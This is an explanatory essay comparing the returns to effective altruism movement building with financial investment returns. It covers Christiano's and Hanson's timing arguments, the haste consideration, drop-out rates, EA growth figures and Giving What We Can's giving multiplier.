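# Returns to effective altruism movement building compared with financial investment returns

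## What is being compared, and how to compare it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good. Its donors mostly support work on global poverty, the treatment of farm animals, and threats to the long-term survival of civilisation. Much of their money pays for direct work on these problems, such as research or handing out bednets. Some of it pays for movement building, which means using money or time to bring people into the movement and deepen their involvement. Since about 2012, people in EA have argued over whether a dollar spent on movement building brings a higher rate of return than a dollar left in the stock market.

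A few organisations recur in that argument. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences and online forum and, according to its own *What is CEA*, supports hundreds of local groups. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Founders Pledge encourages entrepreneurs to pledge money to charity and researches where it should go. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It reports having helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

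The dispute about movement building is part of a wider one about whether to give now or later. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, William MacAskill asks whether a donor would do more good by saving and donating a larger sum in future, or even by borrowing to donate more today. He observes that many people find it odd for an individual donor to save and give later, yet accept the same idea elsewhere. Nobody blames an altruistic 18-year-old for spending four years at university before helping anyone, and few people want Harvard to spend its endowment within a few decades.

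Movement building is hard to classify because the donor gives now in the hope of having more to give later. This makes it a more direct alternative to investing in stocks than funding bednets is.

### The market benchmark

The benchmark for movement building is the real return on shares, meaning the yearly gain after inflation. *The case for investing to give later* (Hoeijmakers, 2020), written while Founders Pledge was considering a long-term investment fund, cites a return of about 5% a year for global shares from 1900 to 2019. At 5%, $100 earns $5 in the first year and $5.25 in the second, because the gains also earn returns. This is called compounding, and it doubles the money in about 14 years.

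Hoeijmakers took his figure from Credit Suisse's yearbook of long-run returns, which UBS now publishes. London Business School's *21st edition of Credit Suisse annual book launches* gives the exact figure for that period as 5.2%, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *stocks have far outperformed over the past 125 years* (2025) gives the same figure for 1900 to 2024. The newest yearbook runs to the end of 2025, and for that period Parkyn and Doyon La Rochelle's *Review of UBS Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026) reports a return of 8.4% a year on the world index before inflation. Adjusting for US inflation of 2.9%, the rate in Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026), leaves about 5.3%.

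American shares did better, at 6.6% after inflation, but an investor in 1900 could not have known that they would. Russian shareholders lost everything in 1917 and again in 2022, according to the trade publication Investment Officer's account of the yearbook's launch. The world figure is therefore fairer for a donor who cannot predict which country's shares will do best.

A forecast of 5% may be a little high. Parkyn and Doyon La Rochelle put the real return on global shares since 2000 at 4.0% a year, and Investment Officer reports that the yearbook projects 4.2% for the coming generation. At that rate, money takes about 17 years to double. Hoeijmakers assumed that a skilled investor could earn 7%, but commenters on his post, including one professional investor, thought that was too high.

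Not all of the return reaches charity, either. A fund can lose its assets through war or confiscation. It can also suffer value drift, where a person's or fund's aims change and the money no longer serves its original purpose. Hoeijmakers thought the available evidence suggested drift of roughly 10% a year among individuals in EA. He guessed 2% for a committed donor who uses safeguards such as a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities. Drift of 2% would reduce a 5% return to about 3%, while at 10% the amount expected to reach charity would shrink every year. He warned that he had spent hardly any time on most of these estimates, so they illustrate how much drift matters but don't establish how large it is.

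### Multipliers and yearly rates

Organisations that recruit or raise money tend to describe their results with a multiplier, which is the amount of resources a programme brings in for each unit it spends. Giving What We Can has measured one for its own work. A multiplier is a total, so comparing it with the stock market's 5% yearly return requires knowing how long the money took to arrive.

With a multiplier of 5, the original money has grown at about 17% a year if the whole fivefold sum arrives after ten years. If it arrives after 33 years, the rate is 5%, and an index fund would have done as well.

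The multiplier should exclude whatever would have happened without the spending, which evaluators call the counterfactual, so a recruit who would have joined anyway adds nothing to it. A donor deciding what to do with the next $100 also needs the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar, rather than the average return on all dollars spent so far. The marginal return can be much lower than the average if a programme reached the most willing people first.

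Even if a multiplier is correct and converts to a yearly rate that beats the market, that isn't enough to decide when to give. The programme may still be there next year, and a donor who invests the money in the meantime will have more to put into it.

### Why a high return is not a reason to hurry

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano built this point into a general argument against a line of reasoning then common among people who compared charities. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had argued, as the economist Robin Hanson reports in *If More Now, Less Later*, that helping people who are sick or short of schooling creates benefits that grow faster than ordinary growth. By Christiano's rough figures, shares earn around 5% in real terms, while the world's poorest people can earn upwards of 20% on what they invest. It seems to follow that a donor should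 give as soon as possible, so that the money compounds at the higher rate.

Christiano accepts that the return is high but denies that it lasts. A poor family given money earns far more on it for some years than shares would pay. But the gains spread to neighbours, employers and customers, and then to the people they deal with, until the gift amounts to a contribution to human activity in general. From then on its effects grow at the same rate as the world economy. In his illustration, a gift that grows 5 percentage points faster than the economy for 15 years ends up about twice as large as one that kept pace.

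If the donor waits a year, the period of high returns still happens, but a year later. The donor gains a year of market returns at the start and gives up a year at the end, when the gift would have been growing at the same rate as the world economy. Christiano put market returns at 1 to 2 percentage points above world growth, so waiting a year is worth an extra 1 to 2%.

To compare giving now with investing for a year and then giving, let *r* be the market return, *g* the growth rate of the economy, and *M* and *M*′ the multipliers that gifts made now and next year earn beyond ordinary growth. After *T* years, a dollar given now is worth *M*(1 + *g*)^*T*, and a dollar invested for a year and then given is worth *M*′(1 + *r*)(1 + *g*)^(*T* − 1). Giving now is better only if *M*′/*M* is smaller than (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). The years at 20% are part of both *M* and *M*′, so they cancel and favour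 neither choice.

Under Christiano's first test, a donor should give now if the multiplier is falling faster than the market return minus economic growth. He thought few causes met this test and that aid to poor countries did not.

The threshold is low, though, and depends on the assumed rates of growth and return. Hoeijmakers uses world growth of about 2% a year, while one of his commenters gives 3.5% for 1960 to 2019. The gap between returns and growth is therefore between 1.5 and 3 percentage points if shares return 5%, or between 0.7 and 2.2 if they return the projected 4.2%. Bonds have returned 1.7% a year worldwide since 1900, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. For a doner who holds them there is no gap, and the test favours giving now even if the multiplier is steady. A multiplier that falls by 2 or 3% a year would also be hard to tell from a stable one in any data that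 charities collect. So the argument refutes the claim that high returns alone are a reason to hurry, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that waiting is better.

The argument depends on the benefits of good deeds spreading out until they grow no faster than everything else. Christiano's second test identifies when that fails. A class of spending outgrows the economy only if its return, multiplied by the share of that return reinvested in the same class, exceeds the economy's growth rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that education returns 20% a year but only a tenth of the gains go back into education. The product is 2%, below world growth of 3%, so education's advantage is temporary. Stocks pass the test with a return of 5% because investors reinvest nearly all their gains in the best investments they can find.

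Passing the test forever is harder, because anything that keeps growing faster than the economy eventually becomes a large part of it. Investors' fortunes don't grow that large because investors die or spend the money, and firms don't because they run out of room to grow.

Christiano allowed that something other than financial investment might pass, and suggested a growing community of effective altruists. Like investors, people who share a donor's values can move their money and effort to the next good opportunity when one is exhausted, so the gains stay in use for the original purpose. He called this plausible but did not quantify it. Hoeijmakers later reached a similar exception from the investor's side. Persuading like-minded people to invest would beat investing one's own money if each dollar persuaded enough of them. In his view, general movement building is certain to qualify only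 if enough people join and enough of them choose to invest. Both leave the case for movement building open until someone measures whether their conditions hold.

### A $100 example

If a recruitment programme turns each dollar it receives into $5 for charity, a donor who gives it $100 today produces $500. A donor who invests the $100 for a year at 5% and then gives $105 produces $525, if the multiplier is still 5. Waiting produces less than giving today only if the multiplier falls below about 4.76 ($500 ÷ $105), a drop of nearly 5% in one year.

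This simple count treats a dollar that reaches charity next year as equal to one that reaches it today. Christiano's test sets a higher bar for waiting, because $500 put to work today will already have begun to have effects by next year. If those effects grow with the world economy at 3%, the comparison is between $515 and $525, and the break-even multiplier rises to about 4.90.

Hanson defends the simpler count. He once said that waiting is worthwhile only if interest rates exceed growth rates, but later decided that any positive rate is enough, provided that charity is needed as much in future as today. He reasons that people who save a dollar, or decline to borrow one, must expect the financial return to help them more later than spending the dollar now would, even counting all the indirect benefits of spending it. They would therefore gain more from a larger gift later. This reasoning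 does not cover people borrowing at higher rates than the donor can earn, and Hanson concedes that a donor set on helping those particular people might want to do it now. That is a sizeable concession if the very poor can really earn 20% on small sums that nobody will lend them. Hanson answers that other people will be in the same position later, and that a donor who waits can do more for them.

On either count, the example ignores growth inside the movement, which is what the two sides dispute. If the recruits invest the $500 at 5%, they too have $525 after a year, and the donor who waited is no longer ahead. If they also recruit others, as supporters of the "haste consideration" expect, and the money behind the movement grows by 10% that year, the early gift has become $550. If recruits kept recruiting, the early donor would stay ahead for as long as the movement grew faster than the market.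 But if the growth soon levelled off, it would be another of Christiano's temporary periods of high returns, and the donor who waited would get the same burst of growth a year later on a gift of $105.

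## Does recruitment keep compounding? The case for each side

### The haste consideration

The best-known argument for recruiting first comes from Matt Wage's *The haste consideration* (2012), an essay on the 80,000 Hours blog. Wage thinks most committed altruists, working at it full time, would need less than two years to recruit one other person who will do at least as much good as they will.

He then compares two lives. In one, you do nothing altruistic for two years and spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the other, you spend the two years recruiting one person who is your equal and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and then you stop. Your recruit does at least as much good as you would have done in the first life, so two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as all the years that follow. Wage expects readers to object that in the first life you might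 go on to recruit ten people, and he answers that your equal would recruit ten as well.

Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, converts this into a yearly rate. If it takes *N* years to create another person like yourself, the rate *r* satisfies (1 + *r*)^*N* = 2. The rate is about 41% a year when *N* = 2 and 15% when *N* = 5, and it doesn't fall to the 5% that shares have returned until *N* = 14. Wage gives no data for his estimate of two years, but recruitment would still match the market if it took seven times as long. The formula's more demanding assumption is that recruits keep recruiting at the same speed.

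The philosopher Toby Ord, in comments Tomasik reproduces, responded to the objection that recruiting people who recruit people resembles a pyramid scheme. He said such schemes fail because each level takes its profit from the level below and the population runs out, whereas nobody in a movement collects a private benefit from later recruits. He compared movement building with hiring at Google, whose founders he thought were right to spend some of their time hiring instead of coding.

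Ord accepted that a group that only recruited would not grow for long, and he guessed that perhaps half its effort should go into direct work. If that doubles the time needed to recruit an equal from two years to four, the rate drops to 19% a year. Ord thought visible direct work would make the group more persuasive, so the drop may be smaller.

In 2020 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt claimed that the resources gathered by longtermism had grown far faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the effects of their actions on the far future. Most of what longtermists call spending therefore looked to him like investment. It pays for research, career development, books and websites in the hope that more people and money will serve the same aims later. He guessed that by 2070, money left in financial markets since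 2020 would account for only a small part of the movement's influence.

Cotton-Barratt gave no figures for this claim, which concerns the average return rather than the marginal one. He recognised this, and thought donors should decide by asking whether their best remaining opportunities were good investments.

### When growth levels off

Tomasik doubts that recruitment can keep compounding. He expects a movement to follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. On that view, starting early helps the movement reach its full size sooner but doesn't change what that size is.

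His example is a series that begins 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods, for a total of 884. If the movement starts one period ahead, the series begins at 2 and has an extra 50 at the end, which raises the total by 5.5% to 933. Someone who saw only the first few periods, when returns were near 100%, might have expected the early start to double the total.

Tomasik also applies the argument to the past. If a movement was growing by 50% a year in 1975, the haste argument implies that a year of work then was worth 58 years of work in 1985 and 191,751 in 2005. He finds that hard to believe of anyone except perhaps a founder such as Peter Singer, whose writing helped start the modern animal rights movement. Even the S-curve seems optimistic to him, because most past movements have shrunk or disappeared.

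He allows that early work can matter enormously if it determines whether an idea ever catches on, or if a deadline such as the arrival of advanced AI comes while growth is still steep.

The S-curve also brings back Christiano's argument that a temporary burst of high returns is no reason to hurry. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's claim, a commenter answered this argument by building on Christiano's exception for people who share the donor's aims. The commenter argued that such recruits, unlike recipients of aid, can move their resources into shares, or something better, once recruiting is no longer worthwhile. A donor who recruits first would then get both the temporary high returns and the later market return.

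This removes the advantage of waiting, but it isn't by itself a reason to hurry. Investing and then recruiting gives the same result as recruiting and then investing, as long as recruiting opportunities stay equally good. Recruiting sooner is better if delay makes recruiting harder or reduces the movement's maximum size. The same commenter imagined a longtermist movement that would eventually reach 10% of the world's population if it began growing now, but only 5% if it began in 50 years. He added that delay could have the opposite effect.

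*Movement building and investing to give later* (2020) describes one way delay could do harm. In its toy model, people become open to longtermism mostly through contact with longtermists, so the number of open people grows each year in proportion to the existing membership. A donor can pay a fixed cost to convert each person who is already open, but can't pay to make anyone open. A donor who saves everything for a critical date may then have more money than there are open people to spend it on. To get the largest membership by that date, the donor may need to spend some money on recruitment early, although the best plan often includes investing a large part of it too. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that ideas spread slowly from person to person.

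### What recruits do with their resources

The economist Philip Trammell argues that philanthropists should often invest for decades or centuries. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…*, he counted some movement building as investment because it turns resources today into more resources next year, but he had three reservations.

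If a campaign finds passionate supporters who give all their money away the following year, it produces a single gain. Gains compound only if recruits are themselves willing to invest or recruit others.

Trammell's second reservation is that financial investment usually creates something, such as a factory, whereas recruitment diverts resources that people would have used for something else. The donor has to subtract the value of that other use. This leads to his third point, that the easiest people to recruit are probably those who were already inclined to help.

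The last two reservations concern Wage's assumption that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing. If the recruit would have done half as much good anyway, two years of recruiting add only half as much good as Wage assumed, and the annual return falls from 41% to 22%. If the recruit would have done 90% as much, the return is 4.9%, slightly below the market's. Trammell suspected that people overestimate the returns to movement building for this reason, but he had not examined detailed numbers.

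Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) quantifies the case for investing. Its example is Mary, a hypothetical member with $1 million who wants to do as much long-term good as possible. She can give the money now or hold it in an index fund for ten years and then give. The model multiplies three factors: the growth of the money, the chance that it survives and still serves her aims, and the change in how much good a dollar can do.

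The result is a 70% chance that Mary does more good by investing. On average she does nine times as much good, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times. Financial returns account for most of the 70%, but the average of nine comes mainly from learning. Many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a real chance that research over the decade would uncover opportunities more than ten times as good. For donors who want to help people alive today, the average falls to 2.1 times and the chance that investing does more good falls to 50%, because researchers have studied that field for much longer.

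An average that depends on a few very good outcomes is fragile. The researcher Carl Shulman criticised the preliminary model in *The case for investing to give later* for drawing its variables independently. Some of its best outcomes combined explosive growth in the movement's wealth with no fall in what the next dollar could achieve, a combination he thought extremely implausible. In the final report, Founders Pledge considered links between its main factors and concluded that they added uncertainty without changing the overall balance.

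Founders Pledge also deliberately left recruitment out of the comparison, as part of what it called investment-like giving, meaning gifts whose main effect is to make more money or people available later. It thought such gifts could match or beat financial investment even over long periods, since recruits can benefit from new research just as a saver can. So the figure of nine supports investing over direct work, but it doesn't show that investing beats movement building.

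### When the donor's aims change

The haste consideration lost support inside the movement partly over whether recruits do benefit from new research. Ryan Carey, who had recruited for EA as a student, wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* (2021) that nobody in the movement seemed to believe the argument any more. He gave three reasons. The first was that growth had slowed sharply since about 2010. The second was that recruits' habits and attitudes had hardened, so when leaders shifted to what they considered higher priorities, members complained that the new message didn't represent them. The third was that easy recruits had run out. Carey had recruited most successfully among close friends from school and a local discussion group, and his later efforts achieved less than his own direct work. He suggested that some students should spend about a month in total on recruitment,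 and others perhaps a year.

A commenter known as AGB replied that changing priorities can be a reason to recruit. In AGB's example, someone in 2015 chooses between a year of work on cause P and a year of recruiting, which will produce two years of work by others. By 2020 that person has decided that cause Q is ten times as valuable as P, but only 25% of the recruits have followed. Their six months of work on Q are worth five years on P, so recruiting did five times as much good as the year of direct work would have. If the other 75% are still doing something useful on P, recruiting did 6.5 times as much good.

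The result changes if the alternative to recruiting was saving rather than direct work. If the person had invested the value of that year in shares returning 5% a year, it would have grown by 28% by 2020. All of it could then have gone to cause Q, making it worth 12.8 years of work on P. Recruiting would match that only if about 60% of the recruits moved to Q. So when donors expect to change their minds, recruiting can easily beat acting on today's beliefs and still lose to saving, because donors can move all their savings to a new cause, but not all their recruits will switch.

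Carey said the reply had changed his thinking a lot, and he had already added a note that hardened views make recruits less useful but do not refute the argument for haste. He still considered recruitment a poor way to deal with uncertainty. In his experience, recruits revised their views only a little, and persuading others hardened the recruiter's own ideas and left less time to improve them.

### Drop-out

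Some recruits stop helping altogether. At the 10% yearly value drift cited in *The case for investing to give later*, a group of 100 people has 90 left after a year. It needs 15 recruits to reach 105, so it must recruit more than 15% of its starting number each year to beat a 5% market return. If the alternative is a fund that itself loses 2% a year to drift, the group needs about 13 recruits to match it.

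The 10% figure may be too high for committed members. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed several small samples in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020). Of 69 people at a CEA retreat in 2014, about ten had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. A comparison of the movement's 2014 and 2018 surveys, which reached a much wider group, suggested a loss of 40% in four years. The table converts Todd's own estimates, which also vary by group, to yearly rates and adds the number of recruits that a group of 100 members would need to grow by 5%.

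| Group | Drop-out or reduced involvement over 5 years | Yearly rate | Recruits needed per 100 members each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most engaged and socially integrated (about 500 people) | 10% | 2% | 7 |
| Roughly the 2,000 most engaged | 20% | 4% | 9 |
| Keen, but not socially integrated | 30% | 7% | 12 |
| Giving What We Can members with little other involvement | 40% | 10% | 15 |

A recruiter's results will probably resemble the lower rows at first, because Todd found that drop-out was concentrated among newer and less engaged people. His estimates assume that the movement continues in something like its 2020 form, and he noted that it had not yet been through a major public scandal. He calculated that the most engaged members had about a 70% chance of staying for their whole career, and would be involved for an average of 30 years out of 40. Even they eventually retire, so recruitment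 must also replace them.

### Young movements and mature ones

In *How valuable is movement growth?*, written five years before his claim about longtermism, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled how the value of a recruit depends on the movement's stage. His model describes each person by awareness (how much they know about the movement) and inclination (how favourably they see it, or would if they knew more). People who are both informed and favourable make up the movement. As awareness spreads, the movement may win general acceptance, run out of useful work, collapse, or settle at a size limited by opposition.

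Where the final size is fixed, an extra recruit only makes growth happen sooner, as in Tomasik's S-curve. The benefit is the distance left to grow multiplied by the time saved:

(eventual size − current size) × time by which growth is brought forward

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, adds ten a day, and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring all its later growth forward by a day, which is worth one day's work from 90,000 people. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years of direct work. If the movement will instead level off at 20,000, each recruit is worth roughly 2.5 years. Cotton-Barratt warned that counting new members probably overstates the benefit, because outreach rarely moves every stage of growth forward equally.

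Tomasik's 5.5% is the gain from starting one period early, as a share of the movement's total. By the formula, that gain is (50 − 1) × 1 = 49, the difference between 884 and 933 in his series. It is small relative to the total but a large return on one extra member in the first period. In the second period the movement is twice as large and growing about twice as fast, so an extra member moves it forward by only half a period, for a gain of about 24. Waiting one period therefore halves the value of a recruit, even though growth will level off.

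On a standard S-curve, one more recruit becomes worth half as much each time the movement doubles in size, at every stage of growth. A donor who can recruit people at the same cost this year or next should therefore recruit now if the movement is growing by more than 5% a year, and invest first if it is growing more slowly. This rule assumes that existing members bring in the new ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that an extra recruit today could have a much smaller long-term effect if outside events drive growth.

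He concluded that growth should generally weigh heavily for a young movement, while direct work is usually better for a mature one. He thought EA was young enough in 2015 to favour growth and might reach millions of people within 20 to 50 years. He valued a new member at about $300,000 of direct work, though he said his figures were "basically pulled out of my head".

Fast recruitment can backfire if it reduces the movement's eventual size. Cotton-Barratt considered a controversial campaign that would bring 300 people into a movement of 10,000 but put off 1% of its potential supporters. If the movement would otherwise have reached a million, it would have 10,000 fewer members at full size. Over the 20 years after growth ends, the campaign would prevent more than twice as much direct work as it created. He therefore advised EA to care at least as much about being liked as about being known,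 and to do direct work that would make it credible.

In a foreword added in 2017, he wrote that the original article had left out the cost of coordinating a larger group. Doubling a movement might add much less than double the value, especially where only some people are well placed to work on a problem. For some problems, the best community could be quite small. A movement of 10,000 that needs only 20,000 people matches his low-ceiling example, where a recruit is worth about 2.5 years of work, even if millions more would be willing to join.

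## What the growth figures and giving multipliers show

### Growth in people

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that EA had about 7,400 active members and that membership had grown 10–20% a year from 2018 to 2020. That is two to four times the 5% that shares have returned. He called his figures "extremely rough" and said he had produced most of them off the top of his head.

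The membership estimate comes from the EA Survey, in which people in the movement rate their own engagement from 1 to 5. The research group Rethink Priorities counted everyone at 3 or above as active. From the 2019 survey, it estimated 6,500 active members, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000. The same method gave a total about 14% higher for the 2020 survey. That increase of about 900 people is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 2019 estimate. Todd thought there was a reasonable chance that membership had not grown at all in 2020.

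Others concluded that EA had stalled over the same period. Google searches for "effective altruism" peaked in 2017 and then fell to about their 2015 level, and the growth rate of Giving What We Can's membership was falling each year. Todd agreed that measures of public reach had flattened. He attributed this to a change of strategy around 2017, when organisations turned from publicity to helping people already interested in EA find useful jobs.

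Both accounts can be right, because people often take several years to become deeply involved. Todd inferred that his estimates missed many recent recruits. But the same delay means that much of the growth in 2018–20 may have come from people who first heard of EA around 2015, so it can't be credited to recruitment spending in 2019. Todd expected the number of highly engaged people to stop growing eventually unless outreach picked up again.

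The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2026) has more recent figures, but they cover only people who use its own programmes. They show moderate declines in 2023 and 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been among EA's largest donors. In 2025 the number of people rose by 20–25% at every level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%. The target for 2026 is 10–15%. CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% in 2025, to $20.5 million, excluding activities it took over that year.

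Some of the growth came from running more events. CEA ran nine introductory "EA Summits", up from three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. Its online forum stayed at about 1,800 regular participants. A long-standing member who used none of CEA's programmes in 2024 but went to a new event in 2025 would count as growth, so the movement itself may have grown by less than 20%.

Fast growth on a flat budget is weak evidence of a high return, because CEA spent almost the same amount in 2024, when participation fell. Something other than the size of the budget must have changed. CEA credits better focus and tactics, and time since the FTX scandal may also have helped. The results from these two years don't show what another million dollars would have achieved, and CEA acknowledges that it needs better ways to measure its marginal return.

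hbesceli (2026), a former CEA employee, argues in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that EA is dying as a community even if participation is rising. hbesceli writes that many experienced members avoid the EA label and rarely take part, while newcomers pass through a recruitment funnel that leads them to conclusions other people have already reached. hbesceli ran CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021 and judged them mainly by examples of members who had gone on to promising jobs. Organisers therefore had a reason to steer people towards jobs CEA would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited them.

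Most of hbesceli's evidence is personal impression, but so is much of CEA's evidence that morale has recovered. The point about incentives is stronger, because when funders reward recruiters for a number, recruiters can raise it without doing more good, which would make the measured return higher than the true one.

### Growth in money

Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes by July 2021, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. He calculated the growth rate as 37% a year over five years, which would make the movement look like a very good investment.

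FTX's founders accounted for $16.5 billion of the total. Todd warned at the time that the company could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. It collapsed in 2022, and the money never reached charity. Excluding FTX's share, the 2021 total is $29.6 billion and the same method gives growth of 24% a year. Counting 2015 to 2021 as six years instead of five lowers that to 20%.

Todd expected another $22.5 billion from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz's fortune had grown from $8 billion in 2015 to $25 billion, and Todd assumed the couple would give away 90% of it. This fortune accounts for about three-quarters of the growth that remains after FTX is removed. Todd attributed its rise to Facebook's share price and the stock market listing of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Anyone who held Facebook shares would have earned the same return on them without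 doing any movement building. Winning the couple's support may have been a huge success for movement building, but they were already major donors by 2015, so it isn't part of the growth that Todd measured.

Todd guessed that the remaining sources had grown 2.5-fold, or about 20% a year over five years. They include $2 billion from other cryptocurrency donors, so market gains explain some of that growth too. Giving also grew by about 21% a year, from perhaps $160 million in 2015 to $420 million in early 2020. But about 60% of that giving came through Open Philanthropy, so the trend mostly reflects how fast one funder chose to spend.

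Since donors were giving away only about 1% of their committed money each year, Todd moved slightly towards favouring giving now. Most people at a 2020 meeting of EA leaders had wanted a higher rate, with a median of 3%. Todd also thought money had grown faster than the number of people able to use it well. If so, recruits who could run large projects had become more valuable to the movement, while those who could only donate had become less valuable.

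More recent figures mostly describe giving and pledges, and don't update Todd's total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

A new group of donors may be as important as FTX once seemed. Fortune (2026) reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each has $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion in total. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that EA will have an outsized influence on where Anthropic's staff give, and notes that two of the co-founders, Dario Amodei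 and Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Nobody knows yet how much will go to causes that EA favours, and the total depends on the value of a single company, as FTX's giving did.

### Why a growth rate is not a return

A movement that goes from 1,000 members to 1,200 has grown by 20% whether it spent $100,000 on recruitment or $100 million. To find the return, a donor needs to know how many of the 200 new members joined because of the spending, what they will contribute, and what it cost to recruit them.

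Members' contributions also vary greatly. *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* (Grilo, 2023) estimated that 2.75% of the people who pledged between 2009 and 2022 accounted for half of the donations the organisation had caused. Todd similarly said that one person in a senior government post might achieve as much as thousands of other members. The movement's resources could therefore double without any growth in membership, or barely change even if membership grew by 20%.

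Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said in 2026 that measuring the career changes and donations its work produces was a top priority, but that they did not yet have estimates they could defend. CEA has a partial figure for 2025, when people at its conferences made 151 lifetime pledges and 205 trial pledges to Giving What We Can. It values these pledges at $2.6 million, using Giving What We Can's own estimates, but has not worked out how much of that amount is due to its work. Giving What We Can also counts new pledges in its results, so adding the two organisations' returns together would count some donations twice.

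### How Giving What We Can calculates its multiplier

Giving What We Can is the best-measured case, partly because donations are easier to add up than careers. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that $2.3 million of spending produced $16 million of value for highly effective charities, a multiplier of 7. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated a multiplier of 6 for the two previous years and explained the method in detail.

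Most of the value comes from the 10% pledge, which lasts until retirement. Whitfield expects an average new pledger to donate about $100,000, but credits the organisation with only $15,000 of that.

| Step in the calculation | Amount per pledge |
|---|---|
| Donations the pledger records over 35 years | $88,199 |
| Add an estimate of unrecorded donations (× 1.14) | $100,600 |
| Discount later donations by 3.5% a year | $60,960 |
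| Keep only gifts to highly effective charities (77%) | $47,192 |
| Keep only gifts that Giving What We Can caused (33%) | $15,446 |

The first row already accounts for drop-out. In the first year, 59% of pledgers record a donation. The share falls quickly and then levels off at 28%, and those who still record donations give about $8,500 a year. If the share stayed at 59%, the first row would be about $177,000, so drop-out halves the value of a pledge. Some pledgers who record no donations may still give, but Whitfield's surveys showed little sign that most of them do.

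Whitfield had only about ten years of data, so the 28% for later years is an extrapolation. The 2025 evaluation found that people drop out faster than he had thought, but that those who stay give more over time. The two changes roughly cancelled out, leaving the value of a pledge at about $15,000.

The 33% in the last row relies on pledgers' own accounts of how much Giving What We Can influenced their giving. Whitfield assumed that the organization had half as much influence on people who didn't answer the surveys. He credited it with 14% of donations from the largest donors he surveyed, compared with 37% for everyone else. He left out four pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year because he found no evidence that it had affected them. The 2025 evaluation reports growing evidence of influence on some donors of that size, which could matter a great deal if Anthropic's staff give as much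 as they have promised.

Even a donation that Giving What We Can caused may add less than its full value. Founders Pledge points out that the donation could displace money from another funder and divert the donor's money from other uses.

Whitfield reached the multiplier of 6 by starting with $20.4 million from pledges and adding $7.0 million from other donations through the organisation's website. He then subtracted $3.9 million for what its staff might have donated if they had taken better-paid jobs, and divided the result by costs of $3.9 million. When he chose a pessimistic value for every input, the multiplier fell to 0.9, though he thought it very unlikely that all the inputs would be wrong in the same direction.

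The multiplier also rests on the assumption that all highly effective charities are equally good. Whitfield acknowledged in a later discussion that the multiplier is lower for anyone who thinks one cause matters much more than the rest. In 2023–24, 45% of pledge donations went to global health and wellbeing, so a donor who valued only that cause would have to exclude more than half of the money.

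### Outside estimates

Grilo (2025), in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, recalculated the 2023–24 result with a different forecast of future donations. He fitted a trend to the giving of each year's group of pledgers instead of assuming that drop-out levels off. His preferred model gives a multiplier of 8.4 and a value of about $21,700 per pledge, but the trends fit the data poorly and vary widely. Giving per pledger fell by about 4% a year on average, but by 11–29% a year among people who joined between 2019 and 2022. Those steep falls may be the early drop-out that Whitfield's model already includes. Grilo kept Whitfield's estimate of how much giving the organisation caused, so his result does not test that estimate, which is the most doubtful step.

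*GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which advises donors and makes grants, estimates the marginal return at about 13 for 2025. A commenter noted that a later version of the calculation gave 10. The result was 0 with pessimistic values for all the important inputs and 100 with optimistic ones.

CEARCH's estimate of the marginal return is higher than the average of 7 that Giving What We Can later reported for the same year, which is odd for a marginal return. The estimate is higher because CEARCH expected pledgers' giving to stay roughly level for about 30 years, while Whitfield's newer data showed it falling.

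CEARCH allowed for diminishing returns by assuming that the last 30% of the budget would produce only 11% of the results. A dollar in that last part would do about 36% as much as an average dollar, which would reduce Whitfield's multiplier of 6 to roughly 2. Grilo took a lower ratio of 17.6% from CEARCH's estimates and got a multiplier of 1.06, which would make giving to Giving What We Can hardly better than giving directly to the charities it supports. Whitfield replied that the marginal return was probably much closer to the average, because the average includes fixed costs such as running the donation website, while extra money mostly pays for finding new pledgers. Giving What We Can takes on new recruitment work only if it expects a multiplier above 5.

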